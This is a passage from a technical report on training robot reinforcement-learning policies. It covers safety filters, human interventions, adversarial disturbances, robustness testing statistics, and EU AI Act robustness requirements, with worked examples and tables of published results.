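Whether the robot learns about the danger depends on what goes into its data when the person steps in. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) sets out the main options for automatic safety filters, programs that replace dangerous actions with safe ones. An on-policy learner has to record the action it attempted, because its updates assume that its own policy chose the action. An off-policy learner can record either the attempted action or the replacement. Both kinds of learner can add a penalty. The table applies these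 options to the ledge, assuming that the robot still receives its reward after a catch.

| Recorded after a catch | Apparent value of the short route | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| The slip, followed by the safe outcome | 10 | Slipping looks as good as stepping correctly |
| The replacement step only | 10 | The correct step, but not what a slip costs |
| Nothing; the run is thrown away | 10 | The ledge looks as if nobody ever slips there |
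| The slip and a penalty of 5 | 9.5 | Slipping is slightly bad, and the short route is still best |
| The slip and a penalty of 110 | −1 | The long route is best unless it can slip less often |

Recording the slip without a penalty is the most dangerous choice, because the robot may then start slipping more often. Recording the replacement could reduce the slips, especially if the policy also copies it, but it can't help if the slips come from something the robot doesn't control, such as a worn wheel. A penalty changes the robot's choice of route only if it is larger than 20, which makes the short route appear worth less than 8. At 110, which is the lost payment plus the cost of the fall, the robot values the short route exactly as it would without the person.

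In practice, nobody knows the right penalty in advance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by basing it on the squared size of the correction, so that small corrections incur little penalty. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, object that the size of a correction may not reflect the danger. For example, a two-centimetre correction on a ledge may prevent more harm than a half-metre correction on open ground.

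Their alternative is to work out what the attempted action would have done. If φ measures how dangerous a state is and f predicts the next state, the "imaginary cost" of attempting action a when the filter substitutes a* is

$$\Delta\phi = \phi(f(s,a)) - \phi(f(s,a^*)).$$

In the ledge example, the robot would record the predicted fall as a cost without actually falling. Training then searches for a policy that keeps this cost at or below zero at every step. But the method needs a simulator to predict the next state during training, and its theory assumes these predictions are exact. A human supervisor can report that a step looked dangerous, but usually can't say how far the robot would have fallen.

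Sun and colleagues also prove that if a policy starts in a safe state and never incurs an imaginary cost, meaning the filter never has to act, it follows the same path with or without the filter. This suggests counting catches late in training to check whether the policy still needs the filter, but the count has to cover enough runs. On the ledge, it would take about 165 runs without a catch to show, with 95% confidence, that the slip rate is below the 1.8% at which the short route becomes the better choice.

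### On-policy and off-policy learners

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions change what an agent learns about its task. They compared two tabular algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning. Sarsa is on-policy and updates an action's value using the next action taken. If a person interrupts, that next action is the person's, so Sarsa learns the value of the policy and the supervisor together. Q-learning is off-policy and uses the highest-valued next action, whether or not it is taken.

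They prove that interrupted Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Sarsa doesn't always do so, but it does with a small change: its update uses a next action drawn from its own policy, even if a person overrode that policy. The critic described in the first section also updates this way.

In the ledge example, suppose the 10% of slips come from the robot's exploration, and its estimates already include the penalty of 100 for a slip, learned from some other source. Ordinary Sarsa updates from the person's safe next step, so it values the short route at 10. The modified version accounts for its own policy's one-in-ten chance of slipping and values the route at −1. Q-learning assumes the best next step, so it also gives 10. That is correct if exploration stops when training ends, but wrong if the robot keeps slipping for some other reason.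 Off-policy learning can keep the supervisor from distorting the values, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will be safe alone.

The proof also has conditions that sit badly with blocking:

- The task has a finite number of states, and the learner can get from any of them to any other. This excludes damage that nobody can repair.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.
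- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its exploration gradually fades.
- An interruption must therefore sometimes fail to take effect. Its probability of working can rise towards 1, but only slowly.

Orseau and Armstrong show that one sufficient schedule sets the probability that an interruption takes effect to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, one interruption in 14 would still fail after a million steps. Saunders and colleagues aimed to block every catastrophic action. If every one is blocked, the learner never experiences the consequences, so a penalty or a simulator has to supply that information. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their result extends to methods that search directly for a policy, and their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover neural networks, so the result doesn't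 apply to most systems in this field.

### Removing the protection after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested the dependence directly. A simulated agent had to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter limited how fast it could approach the nearest one:

$$\nabla h(q)\cdot v \ge -\alpha\,h(q),$$

where h is the remaining distance at position q, v is the agent's velocity and α is a constant. If α were 2 per second, the agent could approach at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but at only 0.2 from ten centimetres. When the agent proposed something faster, the filter substituted the closest velocity that met the limit. In some versions, the agent also received a penalty that depended on how far it had exceeded the limit and how much the filter had to change.

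The success rates come from 1,000 random test environments.

| Protection in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

As the ledge example suggests, the agent that trained with only the filter did worse without it than the agent that never had any protection. The unprotected agent had lost reward for hitting obstacles, while the filtered agent had learned that heading for them does no harm. The gap is far too large to be explained by chance differences in the test environments, although the figures appear to come from one trained policy per method.

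Both versions with the filter converged faster than the other two and were safe throughout training. The difference between them appeared only in the test without the filter, and learning speed would not have predicted it.

The penalty seems to account for most of the agent's success with the filter off, since training with the filter as well raised it by less than a percentage point. The filter may matter more under disturbances. When Yang and colleagues added random noise to the agent's motion, the agent trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time with the filter off, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented the collisions that the penalty-only agent had to experience, which would be reason enough to use both when training a physical robot.

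They then used the combined method to train a humanoid robot in simulation and let it walk in the real world without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when it was commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. A policy trained without the safety terms stumbled on the same stairs. They report no success rates for these demonstrations, which don't include a robot trained with the filter alone.

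People supervise less consistently than this filter and miss some dangerous actions, which causes accidents but also gives the learner a little experience of those actions. The closest human comparison is HI-RL in the Hug-DRL experiments. HI-RL penalised takeovers, yet its cars did badly once the drivers left, so a penalty doesn't always prevent dependence. But those cars had very little practice, whereas Yang and colleagues trained in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

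### Keeping the protection in place

Training without protection doesn't reliably produce a safe policy. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated agents had to cross slippery ground near lava. Agents with a shield, a program that blocks actions whose calculated risk is too high, earned high rewards early in training and rarely broke the safety rule. Agents without one eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept sliding into the lava. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) found that unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one of its environments, while no shielded agent reached an unsafe state at any point.

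If the protection will stay in place after training, dependence on it matters much less, and training with it can help. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter with a strict guarantee allowed no violations on two tasks in five training runs, and on one of them the policy earned a significantly higher return than a learner without a filter. Adding a filter only after training can hurt performance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone with a policy trained without a filter, and it followed its path poorly because it kept pushing against the limits and the filter kept stopping it. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

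*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that seldom trigger it. Saunders and colleagues planned something similar, with a Blocker that stays in place permanently. A person can rarely supervise a robot indefinitely, so a robot trained under human protection needs either an automatic replacement for the person or a test without protection. An automatic filter also needs the locations of obstacles, which are difficult to determine with the noisy sensors on real robots. This was one reason Yang and colleagues wanted a policy that could work without a filter.

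## Humans who make the training harder

In the experiments so far, people intervened to help or protect the learner. A person can also make training harder by pulling, pushing or moving things, so that the robot has to learn to cope. In a 2019 experiment with a simulated arm, this made the robot succeed more often both with and without disturbances. But the robot needs a fair chance of overcoming a disturbance to learn from it, and too strong an opponent can leave a policy worse than one trained without an opponent.

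### Pulling objects out of a robot's grip

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, had 25 people try to snatch objects from a simulated Baxter robot. The robot looks at the object from above and chooses a position and an angle for its gripper. If it gets hold of the object, the person presses a key to pull in one of six directions. The robot's reward is

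$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the grasp fails} \\ 1 & \text{if the robot keeps hold of the object} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if the person snatches it} \end{cases}$$

A neural network predicts this reward for each possible grasp, and training moves the prediction towards the reward the robot received. Each episode contains a single decision, so this is about the simplest form of reinforcement learning.

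The constant α sets how much the snatching counts. Suppose a loose grasp picks up the object 90% of the time but loses it to 80% of pulls, while a firm grasp picks it up 70% of the time and loses it to 10% of pulls. With α = 0, the loose grasp is worth 0.90 and the firm one 0.70. With α = 1, they are worth 0.18 and 0.63. The robot should switch to the firm grasp once α exceeds about 0.31, trading some undisturbed success for robustness.

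The network first trained without an opponent, because a person can only pull on an object the robot has picked up. Each participant then trained it on one of five objects, for 45 attempts over about ten minutes. The experimenter told them to make the robot fail, but didn't tell them it was learning. For comparison, Duan and colleagues trained one robot against a simulated adversary (a second network that learned which pulls worked) and another with no adversary. They tested every policy on 50 attempts with random pulls and no participant present.

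Each cell gives the success rate before and then after the random pull. The human column averages five participants per object.

| Object | Human adversary | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 67% → 40% | 60% → 38% | 14% → 4% |
| T-shape | 64% → 47% | 76% → 54% | 52% → 34% |
| Half-nut | 40% → 36% | 42% → 38% | 40% → 36% |
| Round nut | 72% → 46% | 54% → 50% | 80% → 40% |
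| Stick | 93% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 50% → 18% |
| Average | 67% → 47% | 59% → 47% | 47% → 26% |

The human adversary helped most with the bottle and the stick. Duan and colleagues explain that these objects have few firm grasps, so a robot practising alone settles for poor ones, while the two nuts have curved parts that are easy to hold firmly. On the half-nut, training with each of the five participants produced exactly the same scores as training without an adversary.

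On average, the robot trained by people lost almost as much to the pulls as the robot with no adversary. Its success rate fell by 20 percentage points, compared with 21. Most of the human-trained robot's advantage under disturbance came from grasping the object more often. It kept hold of 70% of the objects it grasped, compared with 56% for the robot with no adversary and 79% for the robot with the simulated one.

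Duan and colleagues found no significant difference between human and simulated adversaries, although they had expected people to do better because people can see where a grasp is weak. One reason is that a weak grasp on the bottle fails under a pull in almost any direction, so knowing where to pull adds little. On the stick, however, several grasps failed only when someone pulled along its length. If two of the six directions run along the stick, random pulls expose such a grasp a third of the time, while a person who understands the problem can expose it every time. Each comparison condition also appears to have had only one training run per object, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

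Disturbances can produce firmer grasps even when they are random rather than chosen by a person. In *Into My Arms* (2026), random disturbances led a simulated robot to hold a ball with one hand underneath and the other around its middle, and to carry a person closer to its torso. No part of the reward was specifically for a tighter hold.

### Did the robot learn faster?

Duan and colleagues say that the robot quickly learned firm grasps with a human adversary and learned slowly on its own, but they published no learning curves. One participant thought the robot began to respond well after eight to ten attempts, another found its improvement slow, and a third said it was still making mistakes at the end.

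The best evidence on speed comes from a smaller test with all five objects in random positions. After 200 episodes against one of the researchers, the robot succeeded in 52% of undisturbed attempts and 34% of disturbed ones. After 200 episodes against the simulated adversary, it succeeded in 28% and 22%. This suggests that the robot learns in fewer episodes against an expert opponent, but the test compares only one run of each kind, and an expert who designed the system may be a much better opponent than most people.

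Final performance is also unknown. A robot that grasps a bottle 14% of the time has probably not finished learning, and it might have caught up with more practice. All the training and testing took place in a simulator. The test pulls were like the training pulls, so we can't infer from the results how the robot would handle other disturbances or objects it hadn't trained on.

### DART: disturbing the demonstrator

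A person's own demonstrations can also include disturbances. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added random noise to a demonstrator's commands, so the robot kept drifting slightly off course and the person kept steering it back. This is imitation learning, with no reward, and it aims to reduce the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. Like the human corrections in HIL-SERL, it puts recoveries into the data, but the learner's policy never has to control the robot during data collection.

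The noise should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make. Nobody knows those mistakes in advance, so DART estimates them:

1. The person records some demonstrations, and a first policy trains on them.
2. At each recorded state, the system compares the policy's action with the person's. The average pattern of these differences, across all dimensions of the action, gives a covariance matrix Σ̂.
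3. The system multiplies Σ̂ by a constant, because a policy usually makes bigger mistakes once it is in control and drifting.
4. The person records more demonstrations with Gaussian noise of that size and shape.

Suppose the first policy is typically off by 2 millimetres sideways and 0.5 millimetres vertically. With a multiplier of 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 millimetres sideways and 0.9 vertically. The demonstrator therefore mostly corrects sideways errors, the kind the policy tends to make.

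Four people trained a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. Every policy learned from 40 demonstrations, and for DART the last 30 included noise. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of trials, DART with a noise multiplier of 3 in 79%, and DART with a noise multiplier of 6 in 72%. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise was too much for the demonstrators. This is plausible, although the seven-point gap could be due to chance if each person's policy had 20 trials. In simulated walking tasks, noise of equal size in every direction did poorly, which is better evidence that the noise has to fit the task.

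The trials started from varied arrangements, and nobody disturbed the robot during them. They therefore show that the policy coped better with its own errors, but they don't show whether it could recover from being pushed.

DART also proves that noise tightens a bound on the mismatch between training and use. But without noise the bound is infinite, so any finite value is an improvement, and the proof doesn't show how much the noise helps. It also assumes that noise doesn't affect the demonstrator, which is doubtful for people. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) cites newer theory showing that noise in an expert's actions can limit errors that would otherwise grow exponentially.

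Researchers still add noise to demonstrations. *Support2Sim* (2026) adds it to a scripted expert's actions in every second demonstration. It records the action the expert intended instead of the noisy one the arm carried out, so that the policy doesn't learn to copy the noise. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* calculates similar noise in a simulator after the recording, so the demonstrator can work undisturbed.

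### Two newer versions on real robots

In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person guided a robot to put fruit on a plate while a second disturbed the task by moving the fruit or the plate, or by changing the instruction halfway through. A large pretrained model then learned to imitate these demonstrations. When someone moved the objects during testing, it succeeded in 88% of trials, while the same model trained on ordinary demonstrations never succeeded.

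The comparison exaggerates the effect of the disturbances. In the ordinary demonstrations, the fruit stayed near the middle of the table, but the tests placed it anywhere. The model trained on those demonstrations failed every trial with fruit in varied positions, even when nobody moved anything, so its 0% success rate under disturbance is little evidence about its ability to recover. A fairer control would have used demonstrations with varied starting positions and no disturbances.

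The method still looks efficient. According to the published timings, recording and labelling took about 73 minutes with disturbances and 70 without. If both operators worked throughout, that is roughly 127 minutes of human work with disturbances and 70 without. But training on a fifth of the disturbed data, which represents about 25 minutes of human work, gave an average success rate of 65%, compared with 24% for all of the ordinary data. A smaller model trained in a similar way on another robot hesitated back and forth when grasping if the object's height varied. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lacked the capacity for such varied data.

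Disturbances in simulation can also help a real robot. In *HyperSim* (2026), adding simulated recordings with adversarial disturbances raised the robot's success rate from 25% to 60% when a person abruptly moved the object.

*Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to DART's idea but replaces the random noise with a learned disturbance. A network adds a small offset to the operator's commands and holds it for half a second, which gives the person time to react. The network is trained to make the task succeed, but early on it is bad at this and pushes the robot into awkward states. Li and colleagues expect its mistakes to resemble those of a policy trained on the same data, so that the operator demonstrates the recoveries such a policy would need.

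Three operators collected data for three tasks, five to nine times each, and every resulting policy was tested in 20 trials. "With critic" means a critic trained on the recordings picked the best of four actions suggested by the cloned policy.

| Task and training | Clean demonstrations | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable through a hole, cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable through a hole, with critic | 35% | 56% | 67% |
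| Balancing cubes, cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Balancing cubes, with critic | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Removing a keycap, cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Removing a keycap, with critic | 81% | 67% | 84% |

The repeated data collection makes this stronger evidence than most real-robot comparisons. On the cube task, most corrections came while the operator was placing the cubes, when nearly all failures happen. With random noise, many corrections came after the robot had let go, when they were of little use.

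The disturbances initially made the operators fail more often. About a quarter of the way through, their success rate caught up with that of undisturbed operators, and later it was higher, because the network had learned to help. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better demonstrations rather than from recoveries. An operator also has to control the robot throughout, so the method doesn't reduce supervision.

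### What an adversary costs

In reinforcement learning, the usual opponent is a second network trained to make the first one fail. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) survey this work in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* and warn that too much emphasis on attacks can lower performance when there are none. Training is also less stable, because each network faces an opponent that keeps changing. The learner can't keep up if the adversary changes too quickly, and it may forget how to deal with earlier versions if it trains too long against one.

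*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) compares five kinds of adversarial training with SAC, the ordinary algorithm, trained without an adversary, on 15 simulated control tasks. The middle column appears to give the change in reward when a new adversary attacks the finished policy. The last column gives the change when there is no adversary but properties such as mass and friction differ from those in training.

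| Adversary in training | Under attack | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength throughout (RARL) | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Full strength, with randomised learning updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises with the learner's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Skill rises with the learner's progress (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Four of the five adversarial training methods made the policy perform worse under attack than training without an adversary did. Reddi and colleagues attribute this to strong forces that hindered learning. Three of those four methods still made the policy more robust to changed conditions, so adversarial training can improve one kind of robustness while harming another.

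### Why the opposition should start gently

A learner needs to see that some actions work better than others, and a very strong disturbance hides the difference. Suppose that a robot can grasp an object loosely or firmly, with these invented chances of keeping hold of it:

| Pull | Loose grasp holds | Firm grasp holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98% | 99% |
| Medium | 20% | 80% |
| Very strong | 0% | 1% |

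With medium pulls, a few attempts are enough to show that the firm grasp is better. With very strong pulls, there is a 64% chance that 45 attempts with the firm grasp would all fail. With weak pulls, both grasps nearly always hold, so the difference is again hard to detect. Duan and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing a force for each object that would dislodge an unstable grasp but not a stable one. This works when the designers already know how strong a good grasp is.

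Reddi and colleagues saw the same problem in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright and gets a reward only for success. The full-strength adversaries easily prevented success, and the learners trained against them did notably badly. Disturbances can also be unrealistic without being especially strong. For example, if an attack hides the object's position, no grasping skill can make up for it.

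The obvious remedy is to begin gently and increase the difficulty as the learner improves. Schott and colleagues describe methods that strengthen the attack when the learner does well and weaken it when performance falls, and others that let the learner still earn part of the original reward. They also recommend starting with infrequent attacks and alternating them with periods of training without attacks. In *Keep on Going* (2025), the adversary of a simulated humanoid attacks only when the robot is in a vulnerable state.

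QARL increases the adversary's skill instead of its force. The adversary chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(d/τ), where d is the damage it expects and τ is a temperature. If one push would reduce the learner's reward by 3 points and another by 1 point, the adversary picks the more damaging one 55% of the time at τ = 10 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.5. Training starts at a high temperature, so the pushes are almost random, and lowers it only as far as it can while keeping the learner's reward at or above a set minimum.

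The results support increasing skill much more than increasing force. A gradual increase clearly isn't enough by itself, since both methods with rising force did worse under attack than RARL, which used full force from the start. The best method was the researchers' own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Human adversaries may adjust the difficulty without a formula. One of Duan and colleagues' participants pulled the stick outwards until the robot could resist, then switched to pulling it to the right. Another noticed that some pulls were hard for the robot and stopped using them, which made training easier when it should have become harder.

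## When robustness should come before fast convergence

Training a robot to cope with disturbances takes extra hours, and the robot may break things while it practises. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how people will use the robot. If a laboratory arm closes bin lids with a student standing by, it's reasonable to stop training once the success rate looks good. But a robot that works unsupervised near people should be trained until it passes a robustness test, even if its policy reached a high success rate hours earlier.

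### The argument for robustness first

The argument has four premises:

1. A company pays for training once but uses the policy many times.
2. A weakness in the policy keeps causing failures for as long as the company uses it.
3. Some of those failures do permanent harm.
4. Training curves don't reveal rare failures, so a company that stops when the curve levels off won't know about them.

If all four are true, it is better to pay for more training and testing than to discover the weakness in use.

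Training is a one-off effort only if the policy never needs retraining. Retzlaff and colleagues point out that after deployment, developers can keep the policy fixed, let it continue learning, or retrain it when the environment changes. Each retraining repeats part of the original work. If the policy continues learning, the results of a robustness test apply only to the version tested.

Copying a policy also copies its weaknesses, whereas one careless worker doesn't make the others careless. If a company installs a policy on 1,000 robot arms and it fails whenever a bin slides to the left, all 1,000 will fail in that situation.

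Permanent harm matters because the usual remedy of watching for failures, collecting some corrections and training again cannot undo it. Retraining is enough when a robot drops a spoon, but it doesn't help someone the robot has already injured.

The premise about training curves has the best evidence. In the SiLRI experiments, HG-DAgger and SiLRI closed an undisturbed bin almost equally often, but when someone moved the bin, HG-DAgger succeeded in 7% of trials and SiLRI in 93%. If someone moves the bin in 1% of episodes, this 86-point gap changes the overall success rate by only 0.86 percentage points. A training curve averaged over 20 episodes changes in steps of five points, so it could not show the difference.

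### When extra robustness pays for itself

More robust training pays for itself if

$$N \times d \times \Delta \times C > K + A,$$

where N is the number of episodes in use, d is the share of them with a disturbance, Δ is the reduction in the probability of failure when there is one, and C is the cost of each failure. On the other side, K is the extra cost of training and A is the cost of accidents during that extra training.

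In this example, Δ = 0.86 comes from the bin test and all other values are invented. A company expects 10,000 episodes, and someone moves the bin in 1% of them. More robust training prevents 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.86 = 86 failures. This training requires six extra hours of supervised work, at 40 an hour. During those hours the operator moves the bin 200 times, and ten of these attempts end in the kind of failure the company wants to prevent.

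| | Failure breaks the hinge (cost 50) | Someone has to close the lid by hand (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of preventing 86 failures | 4,300 | 86 |
| Six hours of extra work | 240 | 240 |
| Ten failures in training | 500 | 10 |
| Net benefit | 3,560 | −164 |

The extra training is clearly worthwhile when a failure breaks a hinge, and a waste of money when it leaves a lid open that someone can easily close. It breaks even at a cost of about 3.2 per failure. But even at a cost of 1 per failure, the training would pay for itself after about 29,000 episodes of use.

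The conclusion is more sensitive to the disturbance rate than to the 0.86. The 0.86 comes from 15 trials per method and has an approximate 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.94. Across that interval, the benefit for broken hinges ranges from 2,700 to 4,700, so the conclusion holds. But if people move the bin in 0.1% of episodes instead of 1%, the benefit falls to 430 and the training costs more than it saves. Watching a thousand ordinary episodes before deciding would give a rough estimate of the rate.

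The formula also leaves out any loss of performance in undisturbed episodes, which some kinds of adversarial training cause. Undisturbed episodes outnumber disturbed ones by 99 to 1 here, so if failures in both kinds of episode were equally serious, a drop of 0.9 percentage points in undisturbed success would cancel the whole benefit. Detecting a drop that small would take several thousand trials per policy. A company should therefore be wary of a method that improves robustness but noticeably lowers success in undisturbed episodes, unless failures in disturbed episodes are much more serious.

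### Replies to the argument

**Longer training causes its own accidents.** Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a hard trade-off between exploration and safety. In the illustration, accidents already cost about twice as much as the extra work. If the arm broke the hinge every time the operator moved the bin, 200 attempts would cost 10,000, far more than the benefit.

But developers can often choose where a robot practises. They can use a simulator or a fenced area, or have it practise on a cheap replacement hinge, while failures after deployment happen wherever the customer is. The objection is therefore strongest for robots that can only practise where they might do harm, such as a car that has to learn in real traffic.

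Tired operators are likely to miss moments when they should take over from the robot, and takeovers matter most late in training. The sixth hour of supervision may therefore produce worse data than the first, and that data could even lower the performance of a method that copies every correction. Fatigue is a good reason to be sceptical of simply running longer sessions. It is much less of a problem in disturbance tests, because an operator who slides a bin and records the result doesn't have to catch the robot's mistakes in a fraction of a second.

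**Delaying deployment keeps a less safe process in use.** Suppose a factory's existing process injures five people a year. A quickly trained robot would reduce this to three, and a more robust one, ready six months later, would reduce it to one. If the factory waits for the robust robot, there are 2.5 injuries in the first six months and 0.5 in the next six, or three in the first year. The quick robot would also cause three that year, but waiting leads to fewer injuries after that. The best plan is to install the quick robot and replace it with the robust one after six months, which results in two injuries in the first year.

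This reply is convincing when the quick robot is safer than the existing process and the factory uses it to replace that process. Someone still has to test the robot to establish that it is safer. If it would injure eight people a year, installing it early makes things worse.

**Some methods improve both speed and robustness.** SiLRI learned quickly and recovered well, and training with both a filter and a penalty had similar benefits in experiments by Yang and colleagues. When such a method is available, users may not have to give up speed for robustness.

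This reply changes the argument most because it removes much of the case for slow training. There is still a case for testing, since only the disturbance test showed a difference between HG-DAgger and SiLRI on the bin task. Putting robustness first therefore means choosing a method by its results on the robustness test, which a fast method may pass.

### Which features of a use decide the matter

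| Feature | Robustness first | Speed first |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A failure can injure someone or stop a production line | A failure means picking up a spoon |
| Reversibility | The damage is permanent | Someone can put everything back |
| Frequency of disturbance | Too rare to show up in training, but common enough to matter over the policy's life | Almost never, or so often that ordinary training includes plenty |
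| Competent supervisor | Nobody is there, or nobody could react in time | Someone is already there and can stop the robot |
| Ease of retraining | Updates are slow and expensive | A new policy takes an hour, and old failures do no lasting damage |

A separate test is most useful for disturbances that seldom happen while the robot trains, because ordinary training deals fairly well with frequent ones. If people moved the bin in 20% of training episodes, the gap between HG-DAgger and SiLRI would be about 17 percentage points on the training curve, and the learner would get a lot of practice at recovering.

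A supervisor can replace some robustness, but has to be paid. In the illustration, the quickly trained policy fails in 93 of the 100 disturbed episodes, at a cost of 4,650. A supervisor who prevents 90% of those failures reduces this to 465. If each episode lasts ten seconds, watching all 10,000 episodes takes about 28 hours and costs 1,111 in wages, which brings the total to 1,576. The more robust policy costs 1,090, made up of 740 in extra training and 350 in remaining failures. The extra training is therefore cheaper than hiring a supervisor, but not if a supervisor would be there anyway, because supervision then adds no wages and the total is only 465.

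The 90% figure is also optimistic for a hinge that breaks in an instant. Having a supervisor during training does not remove the need for one during use, since the policy may have come to depend on that help.

If the company gets a new type of bin every 1,500 episodes and none of the earlier training carries over, the benefit of robust training for broken hinges is 645 each time, less than the 740 it takes. Robust training is then no longer worthwhile, and a method that converges quickly is valuable. Quick retraining also lets the company fix a weakness soon after finding it, but this helps only if the first few failures are tolerable.

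### Why expected cost is not enough for catastrophes

Suppose one policy breaks 100 hinges over its working life, at a cost of 50 each. Another breaks none but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crushing someone's hand, which an accountant prices at 5 million. Both have an expected cost of 5,000, so they rank equally under the formula.

There are good reasons to treat them differently. The company can budget for 100 broken hinges, and the actual number will be close to the average. The injury either happens or it doesn't, and if it does, the savings from the other 999 cases don't help the injured person, who probably didn't share in the savings from faster training anyway. The one-in-a-thousand estimate is also much less reliable than the count of broken hinges, because the team may never have seen the accident in testing. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is ten times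 higher.

One alternative is to maximise reward subject to a limit on the probability of serious damage. In the form given by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, this is

$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t > \eta\Big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where c is the cost at step t, η is the largest total cost that counts as tolerable, and ε is the accepted probability of exceeding it. With η at 1 million and ε at one in 100,000 over the working life, the policy that breaks hinges passes and the other one fails. Convergence speed then matters only when choosing between policies that pass. A limit on the *expected* total cost, which is another common constraint, would again treat the two policies alike.

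The period covered by the limit matters because small risks accumulate. A catastrophe probability of one in 100,000 per episode gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include the learning process in their definition of safe reinforcement learning, so accidents during training should count towards the limit too.

The worst-case criterion from the first section ignores probabilities altogether, and its usefulness depends on which conditions the designer includes. It offers no protection if the designer leaves out the disturbance that later causes an accident. Including a disturbance that no policy could survive gives every policy the same terrible score, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them.

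### How much testing a claim needs

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 15 trials, the bound is about 18%. A policy that fails 18% of the time would still succeed in all 15 trials in about 5% of such tests. With more trials, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials. The times below are based on 30 seconds per trial, including the reset.

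| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 8 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 50 minutes |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 2,500 hours |

A team with a robot arm could run enough trials in an afternoon to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%, so the usual 15 or 20 trials seem too few. But no laboratory will run 300,000 trials by hand to support a claim of one failure in 100,000. When failures must be that rare, developers need other safeguards, such as hardware that limits how hard the arm can press.

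Showing that a policy fails less than 1% of the time takes more trials if it fails even once. With one failure, it takes 473 trials to show this with 95% confidence. SiLRI failed once in 15 trials with a moved bin, so its true failure rate there could be as high as 28% at the same confidence level.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. HG-DAgger recovered in one of 15 trials and HIL-SERL in five, but two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The larger gap between one success and 14 would almost never occur by chance.

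All these figures assume that the trials are independent and representative of actual use. Suppose a tester uses only five bin positions, and the position alone determines whether the policy succeeds. Repeating each position 60 times gives 300 trials but only five independent results, and the upper bound is then 45%. The disturbances also have to resemble the real ones, because sliding the bin gently shows little about what happens when someone kicks it.

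The bound also applies only to one frozen policy. Another training run with the same method could produce a worse policy, so a claim about the method needs several runs. If a team keeps adjusting the policy and retesting it, a perfect score becomes weaker evidence. With ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 299 trials without failing. The final version should therefore be tested on trials that were not used to select it.

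Causing disturbances deliberately makes testing much more efficient. If the bin moves in 1% of ordinary episodes, a team would have to watch about 30,000 episodes to see 300 disturbed ones, but it can create 300 in an afternoon by moving the bin itself. If the policy recovers in all 300, and the 1% estimate is right, disturbances will cause a failure in fewer than about one in 10,000 ordinary episodes. Failures in undisturbed episodes need a separate test.

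### What EU law requires of the finished system

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk systems include the safety components of certain products and systems for a list of sensitive uses. All of these must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from contact with people. Someone moving a bin in front of the gripper seems to fit this description well.

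The article sets no minimum success rate or number of trials, and no requirement for how quickly the system learns. Under it, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting measures such as human oversight and technical robustness in proportion to risk. This report takes a similar approach, in which a spoon and a person's hand call for different amounts of testing.

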